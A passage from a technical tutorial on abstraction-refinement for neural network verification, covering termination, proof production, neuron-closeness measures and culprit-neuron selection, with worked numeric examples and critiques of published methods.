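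With the same sequence of splits, the loop needs one query if the limit is 48 or more, two if it is at least 33 but below 48, and three if it is at least 25 but below 33. If the limit is below 25, the property is false, but the loop may still need several rounds to find a genuine counterexample. Suppose the limit is 24 and the verifier returns (0.6, 0) in round 1. The fully merged network outputs 28.8 there and the original only 15, so the loop refines. In round 2 the verifier might return (0.8, 0), where the refined network outputs 26.4 and the original 20, so the loop refines again. In round 3, any point the verifier returns is a genuine counterexample, with x₁ above 0.96. The loop would have stopped after one query if the verifier had returned (1, 0) in round 1.

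The second query in the table was avoidable. A single pass through the new network shows that (1, 0) still gives 33, so the verifier must return SAT. Liu and colleagues use this check in their version of the loop. After a spurious counterexample, they keep refining until the abstract network satisfies the limit at that input before running the verifier again. On the running example, their loop would go straight from round 1 to round 3. Skipping the query has a small drawback, because the verifier might have returned a different input, perhaps a genuine counterexample or a better guide to the next split.

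### Why the answers are correct and the loop ends

Every network in the loop over-approximates the original, so an UNSAT answer for any of them also holds for N, provided that the verifier is sound and the merging rule is valid for the permitted inputs. A SAT answer depends on neither condition, because the loop returns it only after computing N(x₀) and finding it above c.

A wrong SAT answer from the verifier usually does limited harm. The program finds that the original network respects the limit at the returned input, then makes an unnecessary split. In the last round, however, every group has one member, so no split remains and the loop cannot continue.

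The loop terminates because each split raises the number of groups by one and no later step lowers it. This number cannot exceed the number of hidden neurons in the prepared network. At that limit, the abstract network is the prepared network, which computes the same function as the original and so cannot produce a spurious counterexample. If the prepared network has n hidden neurons and the first abstract network has g, the loop makes at most n − g splits and n − g + 1 queries.

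For the running example, this gives two splits and three queries, exactly as many as were needed with a limit of 31. For ACAS Xu, with 1,200 neurons after preparation and 24 after full merging, it gives 1,200 − 24 = 1,176 splits. The tighter counts for the last hidden layer, 1,100 and 22, lower this to 1,078. In the version by Liu and colleagues, each refinement step undoes one recorded merge or freeze, so the bound is the number of recorded steps. Cohen and colleagues prove termination for a variant that also adjusts the limit c, by showing that c returns to its original value once the network returns to its original form.

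Neither argument depends on the claim that a split never raises the output. That claim can fail when adjacent layers both contain groups. In the earlier example with sources s₁ and s₂ and destinations d₁ and d₂, merging the sources first and then the destinations gives an output of 2 at x = 1, which matches the original. Splitting the sources while leaving the destinations merged makes the weights into the merged destination max(1, 0) = 1 and max(0, 1) = 1, so its value is 2. Its outgoing weight is also 2, so the output rises to 4.

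Elboher and colleagues justify their claim by observing that one merge turns the refined network back into the previous one, but here it does not. Merging s₁ and s₂ again gives a weight of 1 + 1 = 2 and an output of 4, whereas the loop started from 2. The result is still an over-approximation, but a split has made it coarser, so an input that an earlier split had excluded could return as a false alarm.

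There are two ways to avoid this. The first is to undo a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it. Liu and colleagues prove that the output after each refinement step then stays between the original network's and the previous network's. In the example, the program would have to split the destinations first, because it merged them last. The second way is to calculate every weight between two groups as a sum of maxima, which corresponds to merging from the output back towards the input. A split then leaves the total weight out of a group unchanged and never raises the weights into it, so the program can split the groups in any order. However, the starting point is looser, and the fully merged network in this example would output 4 instead of 2.

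### How large the network can become

The loop can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the property on some abstract network, it may return a counterexample that turns out to be genuine, or the splits may run out and leave the prepared network, on which either answer is final. In the last case, abstraction has saved nothing. For example, in Cohen and colleagues' network with two hidden neurons, the only possible split under their limit of 800 restores the original, and the whole process takes longer than verifying the original directly.

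For larger networks the outcome can be worse, because the prepared network may have up to four times as many hidden neurons as the original. Starting from 24, an ACAS Xu abstraction reaches the original's 300 hidden neurons after 276 splits. Up to 900 more splits may follow, each with another query, and in the basic loop the verifier starts every query from scratch. The bound of 1,176 splits rules out an endless loop, but it is a poor guide to the running time, since a single query can take exponential time in the number of neurons.

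A program could limit the damage by switching to the original network once the abstract one becomes larger. This is sound because the original is the network the loop is meant to verify. The published algorithm contains no such switch, and it isn't obvious when to make it, since Elboher and colleagues found that abstract networks slightly larger than the original could still be faster to verify.

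### When the verifier gives no answer

The termination argument depends on the verifier answering every query. Liu and colleagues describe their tool as sound and complete because the two verifiers it uses, Marabou and Planet, are. Elboher and colleagues also allow incomplete verifiers, which might be faster.

Interval bound propagation, a simple incomplete method, calculates each neuron's range from the ranges in the previous layer. On the V-shaped network with x between −1 and 3, it gives an upper bound of 5, the same as freezing both neurons, although the true maximum is 3. It therefore cannot prove that the output never exceeds 4, even on the original network. Refinement doesn't help because it removes only the error that merging introduced, and this error comes from the verifier.

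An "unknown" answer also leaves step 5 without a counterexample, so the program has no input on which to compare the two networks. It can still split a group on other grounds, such as a large difference between its members' weights, and the loop remains sound and finite. If the answer is still "unknown" when no splits remain, the loop has to report "unknown" as well.

A timeout has much the same effect. If the verifier runs out of time in round 40, the first 39 rounds have shown that the original network respects the limit at up to 39 inputs, which proves nothing about other inputs. The program can split again, but the next network is larger and will often be harder to verify.

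### What a final UNSAT rests on

A user can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the original network. An UNSAT answer comes with no such test, so accepting it means trusting both the verifier and the program that built the abstract network.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the best verifiers may contain bugs and that rounding errors can compromise their soundness. Verifying such complex tools is usually infeasible, but a verifier can output a proof of each UNSAT answer for a much simpler program to check. Only a handful of attempts at this exist for neural networks. One is a version of Marabou, whose proofs are trees. Each branching point splits on a single neuron, which is active on one side and inactive on the other. At each leaf, the remaining constraints are linear and contradict each other.

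The proof of such a contradiction is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. They produce a weighted sum of the equations that must equal 0 but that the bounds on the variables force below 0. By a variant of Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, such a sum exists exactly when the linear equations and bounds are contradictory. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

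The abstract network from round 2 of the running example gives a short proof if the limit is 35. Call its two hidden values a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and t = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), so that 5a + 7t − y = 0. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a is at most 1 and t is at most 4. Each bound passes through a ReLU, so the proof must include it as a separate lemma with its own justification. If y were 35 or more, 5a + 7t − y would be at most 5 + 28 − 35 = −2, but it must equal 0. The proof uses only this equation, with multiplier 1, and the two lemmas, so it needs no case split.

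Proofs for realistic networks are far longer, because the number of case splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The verifier also stores many lemmas it never uses. Isac and colleagues trace which lemmas each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. Across their benchmarks, their best method cuts the average proof size by 37% to 82% and the checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

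Such a proof applies only to the network that the verifier received. When the merging rule fails on negative inputs, as it does for the V-shaped network, a verifier can correctly prove the property for the merged network even though the original violates it.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the proof into two parts, which different tools can supply. The first proves that the query on the abstract network is UNSAT, and the second proves that, if so, the query on the original network is UNSAT too. Together they imply that the property holds for the original. For the limit of 35, the second part could consist of checking that the incoming weights of t (4 and −1) are at least as large as those of v₂ (4 and −1) and v₃ (2 and −3), that its outgoing weight is 3 + 4 = 7, that the outgoing weights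 are positive, and that the inputs are not negative. A checker that requires non-negative inputs would reject the faulty proof for the V-shaped network.

The paper's own rules, however, apply to a different kind of merging, used in the MATLAB toolbox CORA. CORA removes a set of neurons and adds the range of their joint contribution to the biases in the next layer. In the paper's example, three neurons have values in the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. CORA removes them and gives the output neuron an additional bias anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstract network then returns a set of possible outputs, and the property holds if no output in this set violates it.

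Marabou does not accept a range as a bias, but the paper gives two ways to express one. The first replaces the equation for the neuron's sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the range. The second adds an input variable that P confines to the range and connects it directly to the neuron with weight 1. Marabou can produce its usual proof with either one. For the other half, the rules start from the original network, with each bias written as a range of width zero, and show layer by layer that merging can only enlarge the set of outputs. The checker receives the original query and the abstract network and reconstructs the steps in between. It does not have to choose which neurons to merge, and it can use exact arithmetic because its speed matters less.

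The accompanying loop first runs a verifier without producing proofs and attempts the two proofs only after an UNSAT answer. If either fails, the loop refines the network and continues. This avoids wasting effort on proofs for networks that are too coarse, but it weakens the guarantee of termination. If Marabou cannot complete a proof for the original network, no further refinement is possible, and the algorithm has no rule for stopping.

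Marabou's proof production and CORA's merging are already implemented, but in the 2025 paper, Elboher and colleagues leave implementing and evaluating the combined method as next steps. They expect shorter proofs because smaller networks need fewer case splits, but report no proof sizes or running times. The paper also contains no rules for the merging by maximum and sum that Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz introduced, so an UNSAT answer from their loop still depends on the correctness of the program that merges neurons.

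## How closeness between neurons is measured

Full merging needs no measure of closeness, because it puts all neurons of the same layer and category into one group. Using a measure does not change these groups, but it can change the weights if it makes the program alternate between neighbouring layers, where the order of merging matters.

Closeness matters when a program keeps some neurons in separate groups. A program that stops merging early must select which pairs to merge before it stops. One that undoes its merges in reverse order keeps its earliest groups longest, so these should contain the most similar neurons. One that divides a group must select which members stay together.

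If the program merges neurons by the maximum-and-sum rule and the incoming values are non-negative, the choice of closeness measure does not affect soundness, and a poor choice only causes more false alarms. Some of the methods below merge neurons in other ways, and with those a poor choice can lead to a false proof.

### Comparing incoming weights

Elboher and colleagues define the distance between two neurons as the largest difference between their corresponding incoming weights. If aₚ and bₚ are the weights from neuron p in the preceding layer to v and w, the distance is

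D(v, w) = maxₚ |aₚ − bₚ|.

Merging two neurons loses accuracy because the maximum (or minimum) of two weights replaces both. If the two weights are nearly equal, the replacement is close to both. The program therefore merges the pair of neurons with the smallest distance, recalculates the distances with the new neuron's weights, and repeats.

In the running example, the incoming weights are (1, −2) for v₁, (4, −1) for v₂ and (2, −3) for v₃. Three pairs are possible, and each gives a different network with two hidden neurons:

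| Pair merged | Distance | Abstract network | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₃ | 1 | 9·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 30 |
| v₂ and v₃ | 2 | 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 33 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 3 | 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 40 |

The original outputs 25 at (1, 0), so the merges add 5, 8 and 15, with closer pairs adding less. All three merged networks reach their highest output at this input. With the limit of 31 from the previous section, only the network that merges v₁ and v₃ is enough to prove the property. The loop in that section never built this network and had to restore the original. A program that merged the closest pair first and then undid its last merge would have needed two queries instead of three.

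The distance D also gives an upper bound on the error from merging two neurons. Let U be the sum of the values entering the neurons, and let c and d be their outgoing weights to a neuron in the next layer. Assume the entering values and both weights are non-negative. Merging raises each incoming weight by at most D, so each neuron's weighted sum rises by at most D·U, and the ReLU doesn't enlarge the difference. The contribution to the next neuron therefore rises by at most (c + d)·D·U. For v₁ and v₃ on input (1, 0), the bound is 9·1·1 = 9, and the actual rise is 5.

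*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) describes a closely related notion from earlier work, δ-bisimulation. Two neurons in the same layer with the same activation function are δ-bisimilar if their biases and all their corresponding incoming weights differ by at most δ. This uses the same maximum difference, but includes the bias and compares the result with a threshold instead of ranking by it. Chau and colleagues call such measures syntactic, because they use only the network's weights, and call measures based on the neurons' outputs semantic.

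### What the distance leaves out

The error bound contains the outgoing weights and the incoming values as well as D, and the distance ignores both. Take a network with one input and four hidden neurons. Two are pos-inc, with incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weights of 100 each. The other two are neg-dec, with incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of −0.1 each. Neurons of different categories cannot merge, so there are only two possible merges:

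- Merging the pos-inc pair at x = 1 changes its contribution from 100·1 + 100·2 = 300 to 200·2 = 400, an error of 100. The distance is 1.
- Merging the neg-dec pair uses the minimum and changes its contribution from −0.1·1 − 0.1·3 = −0.4 to −0.2·1 = −0.2, an error of 0.2. The distance is 2.

The program would merge the pos-inc pair first, although its error is 500 times as large. Multiplying each distance by the total size of the outgoing weights gives 200 and 0.4, which reverses the ranking. In a network with more layers, this would be only a rough guide, because the effect on the output also depends on all the weights in later layers.

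The maximum over the edges also doesn't reflect how many of them differ. Suppose w's weights exceed v's by 1 on each of 50 incoming edges, while another pair differs by 2 on a single edge. The distances are 1 and 2. If every incoming value is 1, merging raises v's sum by 50 but raises a sum in the other pair by only 2. If the source of an edge is always 0, even a large difference on that edge doesn't affect the sums.

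The distance between neurons also depends on how their weights are scaled. For any positive k, ReLU(k·s) = k·ReLU(s), so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by k and divide its outgoing weights by k without changing the network's output. A neuron with incoming weights (10, 20) and outgoing weight 1 is equivalent to one with incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 10. Its distance from another neuron with incoming weights (1, 2) is 18 in the first form and 0 in the second.

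Rescaling before merging is sound, because the rescaled network is equivalent to the original, and it can help a great deal. In the running example, one can give all three neurons the weight 2 from x₁. Then v₁ has incoming weights (2, −4) and outgoing weight 2.5, v₂ has (2, −0.5) and 6, and v₃ keeps (2, −3) and 4. Full merging now gives

ȳ = 12.5·ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂),

whose highest output is 25, exactly the original's maximum. Without rescaling, the fully merged network reaches 48. The example is a favourable one, since all three neurons peak at the same input, and a different scale may suit a different property. The method of Elboher and colleagues includes no such step. The distances between the rescaled neurons are 1, 2.5 and 3.5, yet no merge costs anything at (1, 0), because the weights differ only on the edge from x₂, which is 0 there.

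### Merging one pair at a time

Always merging the closest pair can produce poor groups even when the measure is good. For example, a network might have one input and four pos-inc neurons with incoming weights 1, 4, 6 and 9 and outgoing weights of 1. At x = 1 it outputs 20. The closest pair is 4 and 6, and merging them gives a neuron with incoming weight 6. That is closer to 9 than to 1, so the next merge adds 9. The resulting groups {1} and {4, 6, 9} give an output of 1 + 3·9 = 28. The groups {1, 4} and {6, 9} would give 2·4 + 2·9 = 26, which is closer to 20, but further merging cannot produce them once 4 and 6 are merged.

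In the same example, the fully merged network outputs 4·9 = 36. Splitting off the neuron with weight 9 lowers this to 27, the lowest output possible from splitting off one neuron, while dividing the group evenly lowers it to 26. Elboher and colleagues only split off single neurons, so their loop would need a second split to get below 27.

*Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent* (2024) objects that existing abstraction-refinement techniques explore only a subset of the possible abstractions and may miss an optimal one. As its title indicates, it uses gradient descent to learn the abstraction instead.

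### Stopping when a sample input breaks the property

Elboher and colleagues combine their distance with a rule for when to stop merging, which they call indicator-guided abstraction. The user selects a finite set of inputs that meet P, at random or so that they cover the input space. After each merge, the program runs these inputs through the abstract network and stops merging once the network violates the property on one of them. In their experiments, comparing all pairs of neurons took negligible time relative to the verification queries. For larger networks, a program could compare only some pairs.

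Suppose the limit is 31 and the only sample input is (1, 0). The original network outputs 25 on this input. Merging v₁ and v₃ raises the output to 30, which is within the limit, and merging v₂ into them as well raises it to 48, above the limit. A verifier would prove the property in one query on the network with output 30, but the printed algorithm returns the one with output 48. The algorithm tests the samples at the start of each pass and then merges, so when it detects a violation, it has already overwritten the last network that passed. Whenever a sample stops the merging, that sample is a counterexample in the returned network, so a correct verifier must answer SAT to the first query. Keeping a copy of the previous network would avoid this.

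The printed algorithm also continues merging while the sample outputs "satisfy Q", although the paper defines Q as the negation of the desired property. Read literally, the algorithm would return the original network unmerged whenever the property holds. The surrounding text makes clear that Q here means the property itself. Neither slip affects soundness, since every network the algorithm produces results from permitted merges.

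The rule works only if some sample lies near the inputs where the output is highest. With (0.5, 0) as the only sample, the fully merged network outputs 24, so merging continues to the end. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces random samples with inputs from an attack on the original network. This Liu is not the lead author of the 2022 paper. The 2025 paper's tool, ARVerifier, uses projected gradient descent, which starts from a random permitted input, repeatedly moves each coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that brings the network closer to a violation, and pulls the input back if it leaves the permitted range. The inputs it visits become the sample set.

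On the running example, an attack that tries to raise the output starts at (0.5, 0.5) and takes steps of 0.25, moving to (0.75, 0.25) and then to (1, 0). The original network's output rises from 4.5 to 12.5 to 25. If the output at (1, 0) were over the limit, the attack would disprove the property before any merging began.

Better samples don't settle whether to stop early at all. On ACAS Xu, Elboher and colleagues found full merging faster in nearly every case.

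### Comparing outputs on sample inputs

Neurons can also be chosen for merging by comparing their outputs on sample inputs. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) argues that similar weights are a narrow and local criterion, and that neurons should be compared by how they behave on relevant inputs. Its method runs a set of inputs through the network and records each neuron's outputs as a list of numbers. Two neurons are similar if their lists are close.

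With the sample inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the lists in the running example are (1, 0, 0) for v₁, (4, 3, 0) for v₂ and (2, 0, 0) for v₃. The straight-line distance is 1 between v₁ and v₃, about 3.6 between v₂ and v₃, and about 4.2 between v₁ and v₂. The weights give the same order. Unlike the weights, the lists depend on the samples. All three neurons output 0 at (0, 1), so they would look identical with that sample alone.

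DeepAbstract groups the neurons of each layer by k-means clustering, which divides points into k clusters so that the squared distances within clusters are small. It works from the first hidden layer to the last, using binary search to find a small number of clusters for each layer that keeps the network's accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, above a chosen threshold. In indicator-guided abstraction, the property itself limits merging instead.

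The merge differs too. In each cluster, the neuron nearest the centre becomes the representative. It keeps its own incoming weights, its outgoing weight becomes the sum over the cluster, and the program deletes the other neurons. The result stays close to the original but may fall below it. For v₁ and v₃, either neuron could be the representative, because both are equally far from the centre. If it is v₁, the abstract network is

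9·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂),

whose highest output is 21. A verifier would correctly prove a limit of 22 for this network, although the original reaches 25. If v₃ is the representative, the output is never below the original's, but that is luck.

With this kind of merge, closeness affects soundness, because a proof for the abstract network carries over to the original only with a bound on the error. Ashok and colleagues give a bound that grows from layer to layer. The error in a layer is at most the preceding layer's error multiplied by the weights, plus the largest distance between a neuron and its representative. In the example, replacing v₃ by v₁ causes an error of at most 1 in the hidden layer, and so at most 4 in the output, because v₃'s outgoing weight is 4. At (1, 0), the abstract network's output is exactly 4 below the original's. A program could allow for this error by checking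 the abstract network against a stricter limit, but the bound holds only for the sampled inputs, while a verification query covers all inputs that meet P.

For inputs near a sample, Ashok and colleagues add a term for the effect of the perturbation. They multiply all the weight matrices of the abstract network together, apply the product to the perturbation and take the absolute value of the result. As printed, this term can be too small, because positive and negative paths cancel in the product. The V-shaped network from the introduction shows the problem without any merging. Its weights give 1·1 + (−1)·2 = −1, so moving x from 0 to −1 should change the output by at most 1, but the output rises from 0 to 2. Taking the absolute value of each weight before multiplying gives 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, which is a valid bound.

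Ashok and colleagues also use the verifier DeepPoly to transfer robustness proofs from the abstract network to the original, as long as the clusters are not too wide. Another option is to use the lists of outputs only to choose which pairs to merge, and then merge them by maximum and sum. The choice of samples could then affect tightness but not soundness. Merging v₁ and v₃ this way again gives the network with output 30.

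### Replacing a neuron by a combination of others

Chau and colleagues extend the output-based approach. They keep a set of neurons in each layer, called the basis, rather than one representative per group, and approximate every other neuron by a weighted sum of the basis neurons' outputs. This method also identifies similarity between neurons that differ only in scale, which the grouping methods miss.

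Suppose neuron i has outgoing weight wᵢ to some neuron in the next layer, and its output is roughly α₁ times that of basis neuron 1 plus α₂ times that of basis neuron 2. The program deletes neuron i, then adds α₁·wᵢ to basis neuron 1's weight to that next-layer neuron and α₂·wᵢ to basis neuron 2's. It updates the basis neurons' weights to every other neuron in the next layer the same way. The basis neurons' incoming weights do not change.

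In the running example, the lists of outputs are (1, 0, 0) for v₁ and (2, 0, 0) for v₃, so v₃ is exactly twice v₁ on the three samples. If v₁ and v₂ form the basis, v₁'s outgoing weight becomes 5 + 2·4 = 13 and the network becomes

13·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

The abstract network gives the correct outputs of 25, 9 and 0 on the samples. But at (1, 0.5), v₁ outputs 0 and v₃ outputs 0.5, so the abstract network outputs 10.5 and the original outputs 12.5. If P restricts x₂ to values between 0.5 and 1, a verifier could prove an upper bound of 11 on the abstract network's output, and the original would violate it.

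Choosing the best basis of a given size is a variant of an NP-complete problem, so Chau and colleagues use two faster rules. The first is greedy: it tests the removal of each neuron in every layer and removes the one whose absence causes the smallest error. The second, which is faster still, keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most over the samples. Here it would keep v₂ and v₃ and replace v₁ with half of v₃. The resulting network happens to be an over-approximation.

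They find the coefficients either by linear programming, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, or by orthogonal projection, which minimises the sum of squared errors. On a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, the greedy rule took 47 seconds on average with projection and 5,130 seconds with linear programming. The variance rule took 1 and 2 seconds respectively, and its accuracy was usually only slightly lower than the greedy rule's, so they recommend the variance rule with projection.

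Their error bound makes the role of depth explicit. For a network with L layers, including input and output, the error at a sampled input is at most

b·(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

Here ε is the largest gap between a neuron and its replacement on the samples, ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix, η limits the weight that the replacements add, and λ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. The bound grows in proportion to ε but exponentially with depth. With six hidden layers, L is 8, so the factor in front of b is 127 for a = 2 and more than a million for a = 10. Chau and colleagues concede that the bound is "still not very practical". They report that the error on new inputs stayed within the error on the samples and was usually much smaller. This result supports using the abstract network as a substitute but doesn't prove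 a property for every permitted input.

They wanted to study abstraction in general rather than build a verifier, and they judge it mainly by accuracy on unseen data. By that standard, comparing outputs works better than comparing weights. In networks with 400 or more neurons, their method could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while the one based on δ-bisimulation could remove 55%. But they acknowledge that comparing weights allows guarantees that aren't restricted to particular inputs. This may matter more than accuracy for verification, because an adversarial input is likely to be unlike the samples.

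### Using the range of each neuron

The range of a neuron's output over all permitted inputs depends on the property being verified, as sample outputs do, but it also accounts for inputs that were not sampled.

The simplest use of ranges requires no comparison between neurons. When CORA deletes a neuron and widens the next layer's biases, as the previous section described, the added uncertainty equals the width of the neuron's range times the size of its outgoing weight, whatever the other neurons do. Deleting two identical neurons that both vary between 0 and 100 would therefore add a lot of uncertainty, although merging them by maximum and sum would add none. The choice of neurons to delete affects only how tight the abstraction is, but soundness depends on the ranges being correct.

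ARVerifier combines ranges with sample outputs and weights. For two neurons v and w in layer i, it calculates

- the interval similarity IS, which is the length of the overlap of their ranges divided by the distance from the lower of the two minimums to the higher of the two maximums;
- the value difference SVD, which is the sum of |v(x) − w(x)| over the sample inputs;
- the weight difference WD, which is the sum of |aₚ − bₚ| over all incoming edges.

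The similarity is then

NS = IS·2ⁱ / (SVD·WD),

and the program merges the pair with the highest value. Summing the weight differences corrects the case in which many small differences look harmless. In the running example, the ranges are 0 to 1 for v₁, 0 to 4 for v₂ and 0 to 2 for v₃. With (1, 0) as the only sample, the values are:

| Pair | IS | SVD | WD | NS without the factor 2ⁱ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
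| v₁ and v₃ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| v₂ and v₃ | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 0.021 |

The ranking again matches the outputs of 30, 33 and 40. The merge uses the maximum and the sum, so the closeness formula affects only how tight the result is. Even wrong ranges or poor samples could not make it unsound.

The factor 2ⁱ favours merges near the output. Liu, Dong and colleagues reason that an error in an early layer passes through more layers and tends to grow on the way. Merging the later layers first also saves time, because it leaves the ranges in the earlier layers unchanged. But for a given set of groups, merging from the input towards the output gives the tightest weights. A program can get the benefits of both orders by choosing the groups from the output backwards and then calculating all the weights from the input forwards.

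Like the distance of Elboher and colleagues, the formula leaves out the outgoing weights. In the four-neuron network with outgoing weights of 100 and −0.1, where x is between 0 and 1 and the sample is x = 1, the similarity without the layer factor is 0.5 for the pair whose merging adds more error and 0.083 for the other pair. ARVerifier would therefore make the same mistake.

The formula also fails when a term in the denominator is zero. Two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases have WD = 0, although they are the best possible pair to merge. Two neurons that are inactive on every sample have SVD = 0, although they may differ on other inputs. Ranges that do not overlap give a similarity of 0, however small the gap. The paper gives no rule for these cases, so an implementation needs its own.

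There is little direct evidence that the combined formula chooses better groups. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the effect of the attack-based samples separately, but not the effect of each factor in the formula. They also compared their tool, ARVerifier, with NARv, the tool of Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022). When merging stopped, ARVerifier's abstract network was smaller on average than NARv's in three of seven benchmark settings and larger in the other four. On ACAS Xu, the averages were 267 neurons for ARVerifier and 274 for NARv. The tools also differ in their samples and in how they remove neurons, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the formula.

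## How the culprit neuron is chosen

After a spurious counterexample, the culprit strategy determines which neuron to split from its group. The loop remains sound even if the choice is poor, but it can run for many more rounds and give the verifier a much larger network than the property requires.

### The largest product

Elboher and colleagues note that several different splits may each remove the same spurious counterexample, and that sometimes no single split removes it. Their rule looks for the neuron that merging has distorted most at the spurious input x. For each original neuron v, represented by the abstract neuron v̄, it calculates

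score(v) = maxᵤ |w(u, v) − w̄(ū, v̄)| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|.

Here u is a neuron in the preceding layer, ū is the abstract neuron that represents u, and w and w̄ are the weights in the original and abstract networks. The first factor depends only on the abstraction and the second also depends on the input. Elboher and colleagues argue that the two together identify the neurons that contributed most to the false alarm. The program splits off the neuron with the highest score.

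In the fully merged running example, the abstract neuron has incoming weights 4 and −1. At the spurious input (1, 0), the neuron outputs 4 and the network outputs 48.

| Neuron | Largest weight difference | Value difference | Score | Output at (1, 0) after splitting it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| v₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| v₃ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The rule splits off v₁, which leads to the three rounds traced earlier when the limit is 31. Splitting off v₂ would have lowered the output to 30, which is also the maximum of the resulting network, so the second query would have proved the property with two hidden neurons. The rule doesn't choose v₂ because its score is 0, the lowest possible.

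### Why a score of zero can mark the best split

The neuron v₂ has the largest weight from both inputs, so the merged group takes its weights from v₂. Merging therefore doesn't distort v₂, which is why it scores 0, but it makes v₁ and v₃ behave as if they had v₂'s weights. Splitting off v₂ lets v₁ and v₃ return to smaller weights and leaves v₂'s own weights unchanged.

For a group of inc neurons in a network with one hidden layer, the fall in the output from splitting off v is

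c·(t − v) + (C − c)·(t − t′),

where c is v's outgoing weight, C is the group's total outgoing weight, t is the group's value before the split and t′ is the value of the remaining group. The first term is the correction to v, and the second is the correction to the neurons it leaves behind. In the running example they are:

- 5·3 + 7·0 = 15 for v₁;
- 3·0 + 9·2 = 18 for v₂;
- 4·2 + 8·0 = 8 for v₃.

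The score reflects only the first term, and only roughly, because it omits the outgoing weights. A neuron that sets all of its group's weights scores 0 at every input, so the rule never selects it, however much the split would help. If the verifier had returned (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), the scores would have been 9, 0 and 6, and the rule would again have chosen v₁. Splitting off v₁ lowers the output at (1, 1) from 36 to 21, whereas splitting off v₂ lowers it to 9, the original network's output.

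This mistake wastes more splits when the group is larger. Take one input x between 0 and 1, fifty neurons with incoming weight 1, and one neuron with incoming weight 10. All outgoing weights are 1, so the original network's output is at most 60, while the fully merged network's output reaches 51·10 = 510. Suppose the limit is 65. At x = 1, each of the fifty neurons scores 9·9 = 81 and the neuron with weight 10 scores 0. The rule therefore splits off the fifty neurons one at a time, and each split lowers the output by 9. It takes all fifty splits to bring the output below 65, which restores the original network. Splitting off the neuron with weight 10 first would have lowered the output to 60 in one split, with only two hidden neurons.

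Calculating both terms takes little more computation than calculating the scores. For each incoming edge, the program stores the largest and second-largest weights in the group. If v has the largest weight, the group's new weight on that edge is the second-largest. Otherwise, the weight stays the same. This gives t′ for every member without rebuilding the network.

Even if the program computes exactly how far each split lowers the output, it can choose badly when it considers only one split at a time. Suppose the last example has a second neuron with weight 10. The original network's output is then at most 70, and the merged network's reaches 520. Splitting off one neuron with weight 10 leaves the other in the group, so the output stays at 520, while splitting off a neuron with weight 1 lowers it to 511. A program that always takes the largest immediate fall would therefore split off all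 fifty neurons with weight 1, although separating the two large neurons from the rest would give the exact output of 70.

Because the score omits outgoing weights, the rule can also select a poor neuron to split when no neuron dominates. In the four-neuron network from the previous section, two pos-inc neurons have incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weights of 100, and two neg-dec neurons have incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of −0.1. At x = 1, the original network outputs 299.6 and the fully merged network outputs 399.8. The neg-dec neuron with incoming weight 3 has the highest score, 2·2 = 4, but splitting it off lowers the output only to 399.6. The pos-inc neuron with incoming weight 1 scores only 1, but splitting it off instead would lower the output to 299.8.

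### Deeper networks

With one hidden layer, the rule always finds a neuron to split. If the abstract output is too high, at least one neuron's value must differ from its abstract neuron's. Both receive the same inputs, so at least one weight must also differ, which makes the score positive.

This argument fails in deeper networks. The rule compares w(u, v), which belongs to a single neuron u, with w̄(ū, v̄), which combines the weights from every neuron in u's group. As a result, the printed algorithm can select a neuron that is already alone in its group. Consider

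y = ReLU(3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(2x)), with x between 0 and 1.

The first hidden layer has two neurons, s₁ = ReLU(x) and s₂ = ReLU(2x), and the second has one, q. Merging s₁ and s₂ gives ReLU(2x) with an outgoing weight of 3 + 3 = 6. At x = 1, this raises q from 9 to 12. The score of q is |3 − 6|·|9 − 12| = 9, while s₁ scores 1 and s₂ scores 0. The rule therefore chooses q, but q was not merged with another neuron, so the only possible split is between s₁ and s₂.

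The opposite failure is also possible, where every score is 0 although the counterexample is spurious. Let the first hidden layer contain r = ReLU(4x) and two identical neurons u₁ = u₂ = ReLU(x). The second layer contains

d₁ = ReLU(r − u₁ − u₂) and d₂ = ReLU(r − 0.5u₁ − 0.5u₂),

and the output is d₁ + d₂. For x between 0 and 1 this is 2x + 3x = 5x, so the output never exceeds 5. Merging u₁ and u₂ has no effect on the output. The abstract neuron has weight −2 to d₁ and −1 to d₂. Merging d₁ and d₂ then takes the larger of these, −1, and gives an output of 2·ReLU(4x − x) = 6x.

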